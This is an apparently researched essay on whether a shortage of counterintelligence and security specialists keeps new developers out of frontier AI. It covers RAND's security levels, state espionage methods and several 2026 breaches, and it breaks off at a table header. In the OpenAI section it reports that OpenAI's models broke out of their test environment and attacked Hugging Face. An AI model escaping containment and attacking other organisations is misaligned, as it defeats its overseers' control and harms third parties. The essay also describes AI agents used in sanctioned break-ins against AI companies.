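# Scarce expertise in defending against intelligence services as a barrier to entering frontier AI

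## What defending an AI developer against an intelligence service requires

A handful of companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model, so foreign intelligence services have good reason to want them. Few engineers and security officers have ever defended an organisation against such a service, and the companies already at the frontier compete for those few. A company trying to enter would have to hire from the same pool. How much the shortage hinders it depends first on what the work involves.

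Model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce but cost little to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief also skips the data collection and years of algorithmic work. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, said in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that theft also removes the safeguards, because the developer cannot monitor a copy running on somebody else's machines and the thief can train away the model's refusals.

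Nevo argues that stealing a model could save a country years, even though models become outdated quickly. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger motive in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They consider a developer close to automating its own research, whose best model is more valuable for speeding up work on the next one than for serving customers. A rival government would want to steal that model or stop the developer from using it, so the defenders have to consider sabotage as well as theft.

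### Five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each the protection needed against the matching class. Nevo gave rough numbers for the classes in the interview.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effort behind one operation, as Nevo estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
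| SL2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities as they come | Often one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly states | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion |

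State-level defence is protection that should hold when a foreign intelligence service has made the organisation a priority target. It corresponds roughly to SL4 and SL5. A developer can need it without being any service's top target, because by RAND's definition the leading states can each mount more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year.

These levels rest on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts and searched the literature for real attacks of each kind. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but did not agree at all about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Nevo thinks past breaches rule out the idea that standard industry practice is enough. He also thinks the pessimists somewhat overstate their case, since states have failed to get some things they wanted. Someone who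 believes SL3 suffices will estimate that a developer must hire far fewer experts.

The fullest description of the SL5 adversary comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In its first draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. These people work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. Nevo spoke of thousands of people rather than one thousand, but both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The budget probably understates the threat. RAND warns against pricing an attack as though the attacker had to buy every tool for it, since an intelligence service already owns most of its tools and reuses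 them.

Nobody claims to be able to stop such an operation today. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the task force hopes to make it an option for developers by 2028 or 2029.

### The people the work calls for

Thiergart and colleagues divide the defence into network, physical, machine, personnel and supply-chain security. Nevo's proposal for a national programme, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, divides it in much the same way. These areas require people from several quite different professions.

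Counterintelligence officers detect and stop foreign spies, including those who recruit or blackmail employees. As Nevo describes it, a recruiter usually doesn't start by offering money, but finds out what an employee already believes, perhaps that AI companies should be more open, and offers a way to act on it. The recruiter then asks for small favours and, once the employee has broken a few rules, can threaten to reveal them. Counterintelligence officers teach staff to recognise such approaches, follow up reports from colleagues and have access suspended in time. Nevo uses a calculation to show why trusting employees is not enough. Suppose a company lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each will not leak them. If the 50 act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent is an illustration and nobody has measured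 it, but the risk of a leak is uncomfortably high for any plausible figure.

The officer must protect techniques and design know-how as well as model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the theft of this knowledge, which sits in code, documents and researchers' heads and can leak through a conversation. Experts consulted for the study rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers of every class.

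Intrusion hunters look for attackers who have already got in, including the patient, well-hidden kind known as advanced persistent threats. These intruders often rely on zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered, and a state can hold a great many. Chinese regulations oblige researchers and companies to report the flaws they find to the government, which according to Nevo passes them to its own hackers. Three layers of defence will stop an attacker with one zero-day but not one with fifty. RAND therefore asks for four independent layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, and for people on the security team who can find new zero-days themselves.

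Hardware and supply-chain engineers test samples to try to make sure that the chips, cables and software are genuine and have not been tampered with. They also negotiate with chip makers over features such as memory that the host computer cannot read. The timing is difficult because these features have to go into the design years before anybody can buy the chip.

A developer also needs specialists in leaking signals. A working computer gives off heat, sound and radio waves and draws a varying current, all of which carry information. RSA, a common encryption method, repeatedly squares and multiplies numbers. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who records the power consumption can work out the key. Governments exploited electromagnetic leaks around the Second World War, but the first unclassified discussion appeared in 1985. The defence is called TEMPEST. For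 machines that hold the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues specify shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide band of frequencies, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

Facility security officers build and run the secure rooms. The draft borrows from ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The draft calls for continuous, windowless walls, interlocking doors, motion sensors and, where sensitive material is kept in the open, a guard response within five minutes.

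Finally, network engineers keep the weights on machines with no internet connection. These machines still need updates and training data, and attackers have many times got into such isolated networks using USB sticks. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, could spread this way. Engineers therefore also limit how much data can leave. One of RAND's two designs for SL5 caps the total leaving the isolated network at 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 40 months.

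A developer cannot make up for missing expertise in one area of security by investing more in another. RAND says explicitly that heavy investment against malicious code does not fix weak physical security or stop an employee recruited by an intelligence service. At SL3, RAND also calls for at least one person on the team to have hands-on experience of capable state attackers, and at SL4 it calls for at least ten.

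### Why ordinary security experience falls short

The attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of software for managing computer networks, shows why defenders need such experience. It began in 2019 and is usually attributed to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Rodriguez and Harris report Nevo's account of the steps. The intruders got inside SolarWinds, probably through a reseller of Microsoft products that still had access to its customers' networks. They then took over the build system, which assembles programmers' files into a finished product, and made it substitute their own files. The source code that SolarWinds's programmers saw was still exactly what they had written. After months of testing on the company's own servers, the intruders sent out the altered program through SolarWinds's update channel, and 18,000 organisations installed it.

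The malware stayed idle for about two weeks, then contacted its operators in traffic that imitated SolarWinds's own. The intruders had also put their files on the list of programs that antivirus tools ignore. From the 18,000 customers who received the malware, they picked more than 200 targets, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and worked through each one by hand. They went undetected for about 14 months.

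A competent security engineer at one of those customers might buy from reputable suppliers, install updates promptly and run good antivirus software. These are sound practices, and RAND recommends them at its lower levels, but in this case the intruders got in through the update. To catch them, she would have had to suspect an approved supplier's own software and recognise a careful human operator in traffic that looked almost normal. Engineers who have spent their careers on phishing emails and ransomware get little practice in either.

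People outside government can do this too. FireEye, a private security firm, apparently noticed the attack, and any engineer can study it now that it is public. But outsiders cannot study attacks that remain secret, and many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Eight of the 38 attack methods in RAND's catalogue are probably beyond criminals and insiders but available to states, so an engineer who has only defended against criminals may never have encountered them. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain state tools or believed them impossible.

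### Skill, vetting and clearance

People discussing this workforce often conflate three things that a person can have separately. The first is skill. A specialist here means someone with working experience of defending against state attackers, wherever they got it. An engineer who dealt with state intruders at Google, for example, may never have worked for a government. Google is on RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

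In private vetting, a company judges whether a person can be trusted by checking their background from lawful private sources, without access to government records. Thiergart and colleagues propose a graded scheme of this kind, with a disclosure form modelled on the one American officials fill in. They call it the strongest approximation of government clearance that the private sector can manage, but inherently limited. They leave open whether it is good enough for SL5.

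A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. Getting one requires a government sponsor and a need for access, and the employer normally needs a facility clearance, the equivalent decision about the company, before its staff can get theirs. A clearance is not evidence of skill, and many people who hold one have never defended a network.

The draft standard calls the top tier of its private scheme a "clearance", which is easy to confuse with a government clearance. The private clearance replaces the government one for entry to the secure rooms, which the company's own security chief accredits. Similarly, RAND asks at SL5 for protection equivalent to what Top Secret material gets but does not require the government to certify it. On paper, a developer could therefore reach SL5 without a single employee who holds a government clearance. In practice,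 both the draft standard and RAND expect that the developer may need government help, and a company without government-cleared staff has no obvious way to receive classified warnings about who is attacking it and how.

### Two meanings of a barrier to entry

Economists have never agreed on what counts as a barrier to entry, and the two classic definitions give different answers about whether a shortage of specialists is one. Joe Bain's *Barriers to New Competition* (1956) defines a barrier as an advantage of established sellers over potential entrants, measured by how far the established sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler's *The Organization of Industry* (1968) defines it as a cost of production that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear but firms already in it do not.

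Suppose defending against an intelligence service costs a developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. An incumbent with 100 million customers pays 50 cents per customer, while an entrant with five million pays $10. Bain counted economies of scale among the sources of barriers to entry, so he would call this gap a barrier if it let incumbents charge more without attracting rivals. Stigler would not, because the incumbent faced the same costs when it was the entrant's size.

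High salaries alone do not meet Stigler's test either. When scarcity raises specialists' pay, incumbents must also pay more or lose the specialists they have. His definition would fit if newcomers had to bear a cost that incumbents did not, which might happen if security requirements came later. In 2024 RAND listed urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully put in place, including insider-threat programmes and tighter control over copies of the weights. Those companies had already built and sold their models. If governments or large customers came to demand defence against state attackers before a newcomer's first release, the newcomer would have to find specialists before it had any revenue to pay them.

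## The case that the shortage keeps new developers out

According to this argument, a new developer expected to withstand foreign intelligence services must hire a team of specialists, and the smallest adequate team is about the same size for a small company as for a large one. People can gain the necessary experience in only a few places, so higher pay mostly moves specialists between employers. Incumbents can pay more, and many specialists would rather join a strong team anyway. The newcomer therefore has to wait to hire its team, and AI moves so fast that a delay of a year or two could keep the company out altogether.

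Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. The closest recent statement comes from Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who runs the security firm Insite Risk Management. In a November 2026 Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Help wanted*, he said that AI firms "have snapped up a lot of security talent" and that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. He did not say how this affects companies trying to enter. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that people in AI security often want more colleagues above all else, but he was describing a need across the whole field. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) lists money and engineering talent among the barriers to entry, but not security staff.

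### Who would demand state-level defence

Governments might require security or reward it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, expects that rules may require developers to secure their weights and suggests that regulators draw on national-security experts to write the requirements. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) suggested cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for developers that reach a given security level. An incumbent with a full team could collect such rewards well before a newcomer did.

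Large customers, most obviously defence ministries, might also insist on protection against intelligence services. Nevo reports that the value of AI-related US federal contracts grew by almost 1,200 percent in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. But a newcomer that couldn't meet this condition would lose only defence work, and could still train a frontier model and sell it to everyone else.

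Developers also publish policies that set their own security requirements based on what a model can do. These policies mostly do not require defence against states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have promised to protect their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public promises. Nevo found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone to cause mass casualties. A newcomer that copied these policies would need few specialists. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights adds that the measures at lower levels are close to best practice, which most frontier developers may already follow.

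That leaves the company's own fear of theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. A young company would be spending money to prevent a loss that no foreign state is publicly known to have inflicted on a competitor. Whether that makes sense depends on how much the company has to lose.

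### Why a small company needs nearly as large a team

Intelligence services choose targets for what they can steal. A model of a given capability is worth the same to them whether the company that trained it employs 50 people or 5,000, so a small company faces the same attackers as a large one. It needs specialists from all the same professions, and keeping a single post staffed around the clock takes four or five people. A company with a tenth of the customers therefore cannot manage with a tenth of the security staff.

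Above that minimum, however, the work grows with the company. A large developer has more employees for a foreign recruiter to approach, more offices and more software. Nevo notes that leading developers can have up to billions of lines of code to secure. At SL3, RAND's main advice is to reduce the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker might get in, and Thiergart thinks SL5 will require developers to simplify their systems radically. A newcomer can keep its systems simple from the start. It can store its weights in one data centre, give very few people access and write little code that touches them, while an incumbent has to rebuild systems that its staff and customers use every day. The newcomer may therefore need a considerably smaller team than the incumbent. The shortage would keep newcomers out only if even that smaller team were hard to recruit.

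### Why higher pay brings few new people

Higher pay attracts newcomers to most occupations within a few years, but experience with state attackers takes longer to acquire. The Straits Times reported that in late 2026 ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, was advertising for an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years of counterintelligence experience. Someone who entered the field in 2026 for the pay would not qualify for that job until 2036. Until then, a company that raises its offer mostly draws people from government or other companies.

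This evidence may slightly overstate the shortage. Falkenberg sells security advice, and Kathy Lavinder, who told Reuters that high pay reflects scarce talent, recruits security staff, so both benefit if companies believe that specialists are rare. Ten years of experience is also only what ASML prefers. An employer that cannot fill a post can accept five years, or hire a good engineer and let her learn from one experienced colleague.

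A newcomer may not have that colleague, which is one reason specialists might prefer an established team. They would see more attacks there and learn more from the people around them. Anthropic uses the danger as a selling point in a job advertisement, calling itself "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for state hackers and advanced criminals. A lone specialist at a start-up risks being blamed for a breach she lacked the means to prevent. She may also doubt that the founders care about espionage. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the lawyer and former Justice Department official John Carlin recalled advising smaller companies that had not thought about espionage at all, whereas Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years.

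However, a start-up can offer a specialist a senior post, freedom to decide how to work and a larger share of the company. The argument is weakest here because it rests on guesses about what specialists want rather than a survey of them.

### What a team is worth to each company

The claim that incumbents can outbid newcomers follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a theft would cost a company V dollars, and a team of specialists lowers the probability of a theft in a given year from p₀ to p₁. The team's protective value for that year is

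(p₀ − p₁) × V

A company that considers only its own losses should pay a security team no more than the amount by which the team reduces its expected losses. Suppose the team would lower the annual probability of losing what is at stake by one percentage point at any company. It would be worth $1 billion a year (0.01 × $100 billion) to an incumbent with $100 billion at stake, and $10 million a year to an entrant with $1 billion at stake.

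Suppose the team consists of 40 people who each cost $500,000 a year, the top of the usual pay range that Reuters reported, for a total of $20 million a year. The incumbent gets back fifty times that amount and could pay each specialist up to $25 million before losing money, while the entrant gets back only half and would break even at $250,000 each.

The calculation makes two simplifications that favour the incumbent. First, it treats a theft as the loss of the whole company. A thief only copies the weights, so the company loses some of its sales and some of its lead but keeps its business. Nevo also points out that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. If a theft would cost the incumbent 5 percent of its $100 billion, the team is worth $50 million a year to it. Second, the calculation assumes that the team would lower both companies' risk by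 one percentage point. An incumbent that already employs a hundred specialists gains little from one more, while the entrant's first hire might make a large difference. But because the incumbent has a hundred times as much at stake, it would still outbid the entrant for a specialist unless she would lower the entrant's risk by more than a hundred times as much as the incumbent's.

A more serious difficulty is that the entrant in this example would not want the team. At market pay it loses money on the team unless the risk falls by more than two percentage points, so nobody needs to outbid it. It would look for 40 specialists only if a government or an indispensable customer insisted. It would then have no business without the team, so the last specialist it needs to satisfy the rule could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to it. That may be far more than she is worth to an incumbent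 as one more member of a large team. Incumbents can therefore outbid newcomers most easily when newcomers have little reason to hire. Under a legal requirement, a well-funded newcomer could match their offers, and the remaining obstacle would be the time it takes to find people and get them cleared.

### How long hiring would take

A frontier developer can afford the salaries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and that single training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. A $20 million security team adds 4 percent to a budget of $500 million, and doubling the team's pay would add another 4 percent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues similarly that the few companies able to afford to build frontier models can also absorb the cost of complying with regulation.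 Secure buildings and hardware may cost far more than the staff. Nevo estimates that a government programme to build full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That expense could also keep newcomers out, but it would do so even if specialists were plentiful.

To see how long recruitment might take, suppose the newcomer needs N specialists, hires h of them a month, and the last one waits c months for a security clearance. Earlier recruits go through their clearances while hiring continues, so only the last wait counts. The team is complete after

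N/h + c months

If a new developer needs 40 specialists, hires two a month and waits eight months for each clearance, it would take 20 + 8 = 28 months to have the full team cleared. All three inputs are assumptions, and changing them would change the answer a good deal.

| Specialists needed | Hires a month | Wait for the last clearance | Team complete after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 8 months | 28 months |
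| 40 | 4 | 8 months | 18 months |
| 40 | 2 | None, because the company relies on private vetting | 20 months |
| 10 | 2 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10 | 2 | None, because the company relies on private vetting | 5 months |

Two hires a month is at least a realistic pace. *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, cites figures from *Fortune* for counterintelligence staff in 2026: 33 at Anthropic by mid-November and 22 at OpenAI. If these are new hires, Anthropic took on about three a month and OpenAI about two. If they are current staff, each company added fewer than two a month. The figures cover only one of the professions a newcomer would need, so a newcomer might hire faster across all of them. But Anthropic and OpenAI are famous and rich, and a company without a product would probably find recruitment harder.

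Whether 28 months is long depends on how fast everyone else is moving. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it. The gap averaged four months, or six under a stricter rule for what counts as catching up. They think the true gap may be wider, because open models do worse on private tests and developers of closed models hold back some of their best ones.

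Suppose a newcomer sets out to match today's best model and releases the result 28 months later. By Edwards and Emberson's estimate, a model about as good would already have been available to download for two years. A sensible company would keep revising its plans and train a newer model. It would also recruit while it raised money, bought chips and built its data centre. If those preparations took 24 months anyway, the shortage would delay it by only four months.

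Developers can also get around the barrier by releasing open models. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the weights are published. A developer that publishes its weights still has to guard against sabotage and the loss of unpublished techniques, but it doesn't need a team to keep spies away from its finished weights. Such developers have come within months of the frontier. Unless governments forbid the publication of powerful models, the shortage can hold back only newcomers that want to keep their weights secret.

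### Whether the delay is a barrier to entry

Stigler's definition does not treat high pay as a barrier, which can sound odd. The economist Dennis Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, imagines a government that allows only 100 companies in an industry and lets them buy their licences on an open market. Every company pays the market price, so by Stigler's definition there is no barrier, although nobody can open a 101st company. Carlton thinks that refusing to call this a barrier mangles the English language. Specialists are like the licences as long as every company can hire them at the same wage.

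The delay, however, could meet Stigler's test. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on SL4. They were earning money without state-level defence. If a government gave incumbents time to comply but made newcomers comply before their first release, only newcomers would go 28 months without revenue. But that cost would come from how the government phased in the rule, and the shortage would determine only its size. The government could remove it by giving newcomers the same grace period.

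Under Bain's test, the delay is a barrier to entry only if it lets incumbents keep prices high. A 28-month delay does not keep a newcomer out unless it falls so far behind that investors give up on it. Incumbents also cannot raise prices much if their customers can switch to an open model that is four months behind. The delay would therefore be a barrier in Bain's sense mainly for work in which four months matter, or for customers who will not use open models.

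McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, define an "antitrust" barrier to entry as a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than immediate, equally costly entry would. The shortage clearly could delay entry. Whether the delay leaves society worse off is debatable, because a newcomer that entered at once with poor security might lose its model to a foreign intelligence service. The shortage seems to fit better into their category of "ancillary" barriers, which do not keep anyone out by themselves but make other barriers worse. A newcomer that has already paid for its chips loses money every month they sit idle, and the risk of a long wait for security staff makes investors more reluctant to buy the chips.

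Carlton would not call the delay a barrier, because he regards the cost of adjusting as a normal part of business, like wages. He would rather analysts estimated how long entry takes. The US merger guidelines that he cites with approval disregard entry that is not timely, which he takes to mean within about two years. By that standard, a newcomer that needs ten specialists and 13 months arrives in time to restrain the incumbents, but one that needs 40 specialists and 28 months does not.

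The answer therefore depends on facts that the example assumes: how many specialists a newcomer needs, how many exist, how many large companies and governments have already hired, how long clearances take and which posts require one. Training could increase the number of people available to hire each month, and outside firms or AI tools could reduce the number a newcomer needs. The argument also depends on the political assumption that somebody will demand state-level defence from a company that has nothing to sell yet.

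## Two rival views: weak incentives and the need for government

The companies already at the frontier can outbid almost anyone for specialists, so they should be well defended if a lack of people is the main cause of poor AI security. Events in 2026 suggest that they were not. Some former employees and outside researchers blame leaders for putting speed first and leaving undone work that their existing staff could have done. Others think that more effort would help only up to a point. They argue that no private employer can reach SL5 through hiring alone, because some of what SL5 requires belongs to governments.

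### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Five people told Reuters, in a November 2026 report published in The Indian Express, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it for them. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed its internal tools for security flaws, although employees often modified the tools.

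Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The New York Times found a similar attitude in emails described in its September report, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (2026). Two employees had warned executives that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

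OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Most of the critics are anonymous, and people who lost an argument with their managers may not give the managers' side fairly, so the emails are stronger evidence than the critics' accounts.

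Preventing the lapses didn't require rare expertise. Any competent engineer can restrict who reads a repository. The main drawback is delay, because researchers then have to ask for access and can't freely reuse each other's code. OpenAI apparently already had people who could do this kind of work. After the attack on Hugging Face, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) lists measures that include checking new code for flaws and looking for employees with more access than they need.

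### Two intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that they exploited a flaw in the outside service that hosts OpenAI's discussion forum to get sign-in credentials that also worked on employees' ChatGPT accounts. They used those accounts to reach OpenAI's shared repository. People familiar with the repository said it held OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. The researchers said they stopped when they realised they could read sensitive data. OpenAI thanked them, cancelled the credentials and limited what such credentials can open. Its own review found only "limited reads" of code changes and of information about the private repositories.

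In October, Cathedral Systems, a young company whose founders had worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for several days without success. They then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages.

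Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or weights. It said it had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI start-up Cognition, still called the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. A developer who resigned from Anthropic in September had already criticised its use of ordinary tools such as Slack for critical work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*.

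Hacktron and Cathedral both sell security, so they benefit from alarming results. On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defences. Even so, both intruders were small teams without a state's resources, and both got in through the kind of ordinary software a new developer would also use.

### How secure the incumbents are

In a February 2024 talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that most developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart's May 2025 estimate was only slightly higher. By mid-2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies were at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place. Anthropic, for example, allowed only approved programs to run on some systems and limited how much data could leave its network, though without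 the hardware enforcement that SL4 requires for that limit.

If these estimates are right, the leading companies gained at most about one security level in two and a half years and still lack defences against state-level attackers. The estimates are rough: Ladish called his an informed guess, and the evidence offered for the SL4 measures comes from Anthropic's own report. They also mainly concern model weights. A company might protect its weights at SL3 while a few researchers with an AI model can still read its code, as seems to have been the case at OpenAI in July.

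Unless somebody holds newcomers to a higher standard than the incumbents have met, a shortage of specialists can't be what separates the two groups.

Anthropic's history supports this. In 2022, when the company was new, its security team was Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. Two years later the team had a few dozen people, led by someone with long experience at Google, and planned to double in size. Evidently a newcomer that cared about security could recruit. But Anthropic started before several rich companies were looking for the same people, and by these estimates the larger team had brought the company to about SL3 by 2026.

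### Why companies choose speed

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. First, much of the harm falls on others. For example, if a foreign power plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that slows down to protect itself may lose to rivals that don't slow down.

The second reason can be put in numbers. Imagine two developers competing for a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If only one takes the time to secure itself, it gets $40 billion and its faster rival gets $60 billion. A developer that skips security also expects to lose $5 billion through theft. The first developer's earnings are then:

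| | The rival secures itself | The rival skips security |
|---|---|---|
| The developer secures itself | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| The developer skips security | $55 billion | $45 billion |

Skipping security earns a company $5 billion more whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and get $45 billion each, although each would have $50 billion if both had secured themselves. Salaries are not part of this calculation. The companies are deterred by the delay that security causes, so a free team of specialists would not change their decision.

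The choice changes if a theft would cost a careless company more than $10 billion, or if a rule forces both companies to slow down together. Poor security can also delay a company's work. OpenAI's spokesman told The New York Times that the company had slowed some AI development, so it lost some of the time it had gained by skipping precautions.

In 2024, Ladish thought that AI companies' own incentives might lead them to reach SL3, and some of them SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget. A company that spent that much while its rivals did not would fall far behind.

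### Late demand and short supply

Someone who believes in the shortage can accept nearly all of this, since weak incentives may have caused it. While developers weren't looking for counterintelligence officers, people with that experience had little reason to leave government for an AI company, and engineers had little reason to learn the work. When several companies started looking in 2026, they had to recruit from a pool that their earlier lack of interest had kept small. A newcomer that had taken security seriously from the start would have to recruit from the same pool.

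Reassigned engineers also can't do some of the work. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. According to Reuters, a member of the Saudi royal family often spoke with him and wanted to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. Noticing such a relationship early is a counterintelligence officer's job, and an engineer skilled at fixing repository permissions has no training in it.

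A company's hiring results after it commits the money can distinguish the two explanations. If it fills its specialist posts within months, the problem was inattention. If the posts stay empty, or the company fills them only by hiring from other developers, specialists are scarce. The figures that Dagens PS cited for counterintelligence staff at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that a famous company can find some specialists once it looks. They don't show where those people came from or whether any were left for a newcomer.

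### What a company cannot hire

Those who look to government argue that even a company with the will, the money and a full team would lack three things, including current intelligence about attackers. A government agency can learn of a planned operation by spying on the service planning it. A former officer who joins a company brings years of experience but no longer receives the secret reports.

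Companies also lack legal powers over their staff. Private vetting can't draw on government records, and only a state can imprison someone for leaking. Nevo thinks adequate screening may require exceptions to employment law, and the rules on nuclear plants offer a precedent.

Some technical knowledge is classified. Nevo notes that the US government has declined to share some of its methods for protecting hardware against tampering. He also thinks that commercial testers cannot reproduce state attackers' most advanced techniques, so a company that passes their tests may still not know how it would fare against an intelligence service.

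A company can gain some of the government's expertise by hiring former officials. They can't reveal the secrets they worked with, but they can use the judgement they developed doing that work, and private firms have caught state attackers before. Intelligence and legal powers, however, stay with the government when an official leaves.

### Aschenbrenner's argument and what followed

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for government involvement. As an OpenAI researcher in 2023, he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider got into the company's Slack channels. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that China would eventually make AI its spies' top priority and that only government could then protect the leading developers. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could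 probably still steal the model weights after an all-out private effort, and that getting the probability into single digits would take something close to a government project.

Aschenbrenner believed that AI companies could defend themselves against ordinary economic espionage but were choosing not to. His example was quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He blamed weak incentives for AI developers' poor security in 2024 and looked to government to provide the stronger security he expected them to need later.

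Aschenbrenner predicted that American developers would leak key AI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended around the middle of 2026, and it is hard to say whether he was right. No public evidence shows such a leak, but Ladish points out that victims never detect most state attacks. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets on China's behalf. Aschenbrenner had already cited the man's arrest as an example, so the verdict supports that example but doesn't confirm his prediction.

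Companies have since improved their security without a government project. Aschenbrenner noted that Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on its own scale in 2024, meaning only the most basic measures. The 2026 estimate puts frontier companies around SL3. This improvement fits his view that companies could do much more by themselves, but it is weak evidence about SL5, which nobody has reached with or without government help.

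Governments also have a poor record on security. Ladish recalled that Chinese hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the US government, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts and relationships. They also took plans for the F-35 fighter, partly through less secure contractors. Aschenbrenner conceded that the government's record was imperfect. The argument for involving the government is that it has powers and information that companies lack, but these would help only if it used them well.

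### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo proposes that the White House lead a two- to three-year programme to make SL5 possible. His aim, which he calls "optionality", is for the government to develop the tools without forcing anyone to use them until AI becomes important enough to national security. The programme would need the state's powers for some parts and mainly its money for others.

| Part of the programme | Who would do it | Could a rich company do without the government? |
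|---|---|---|
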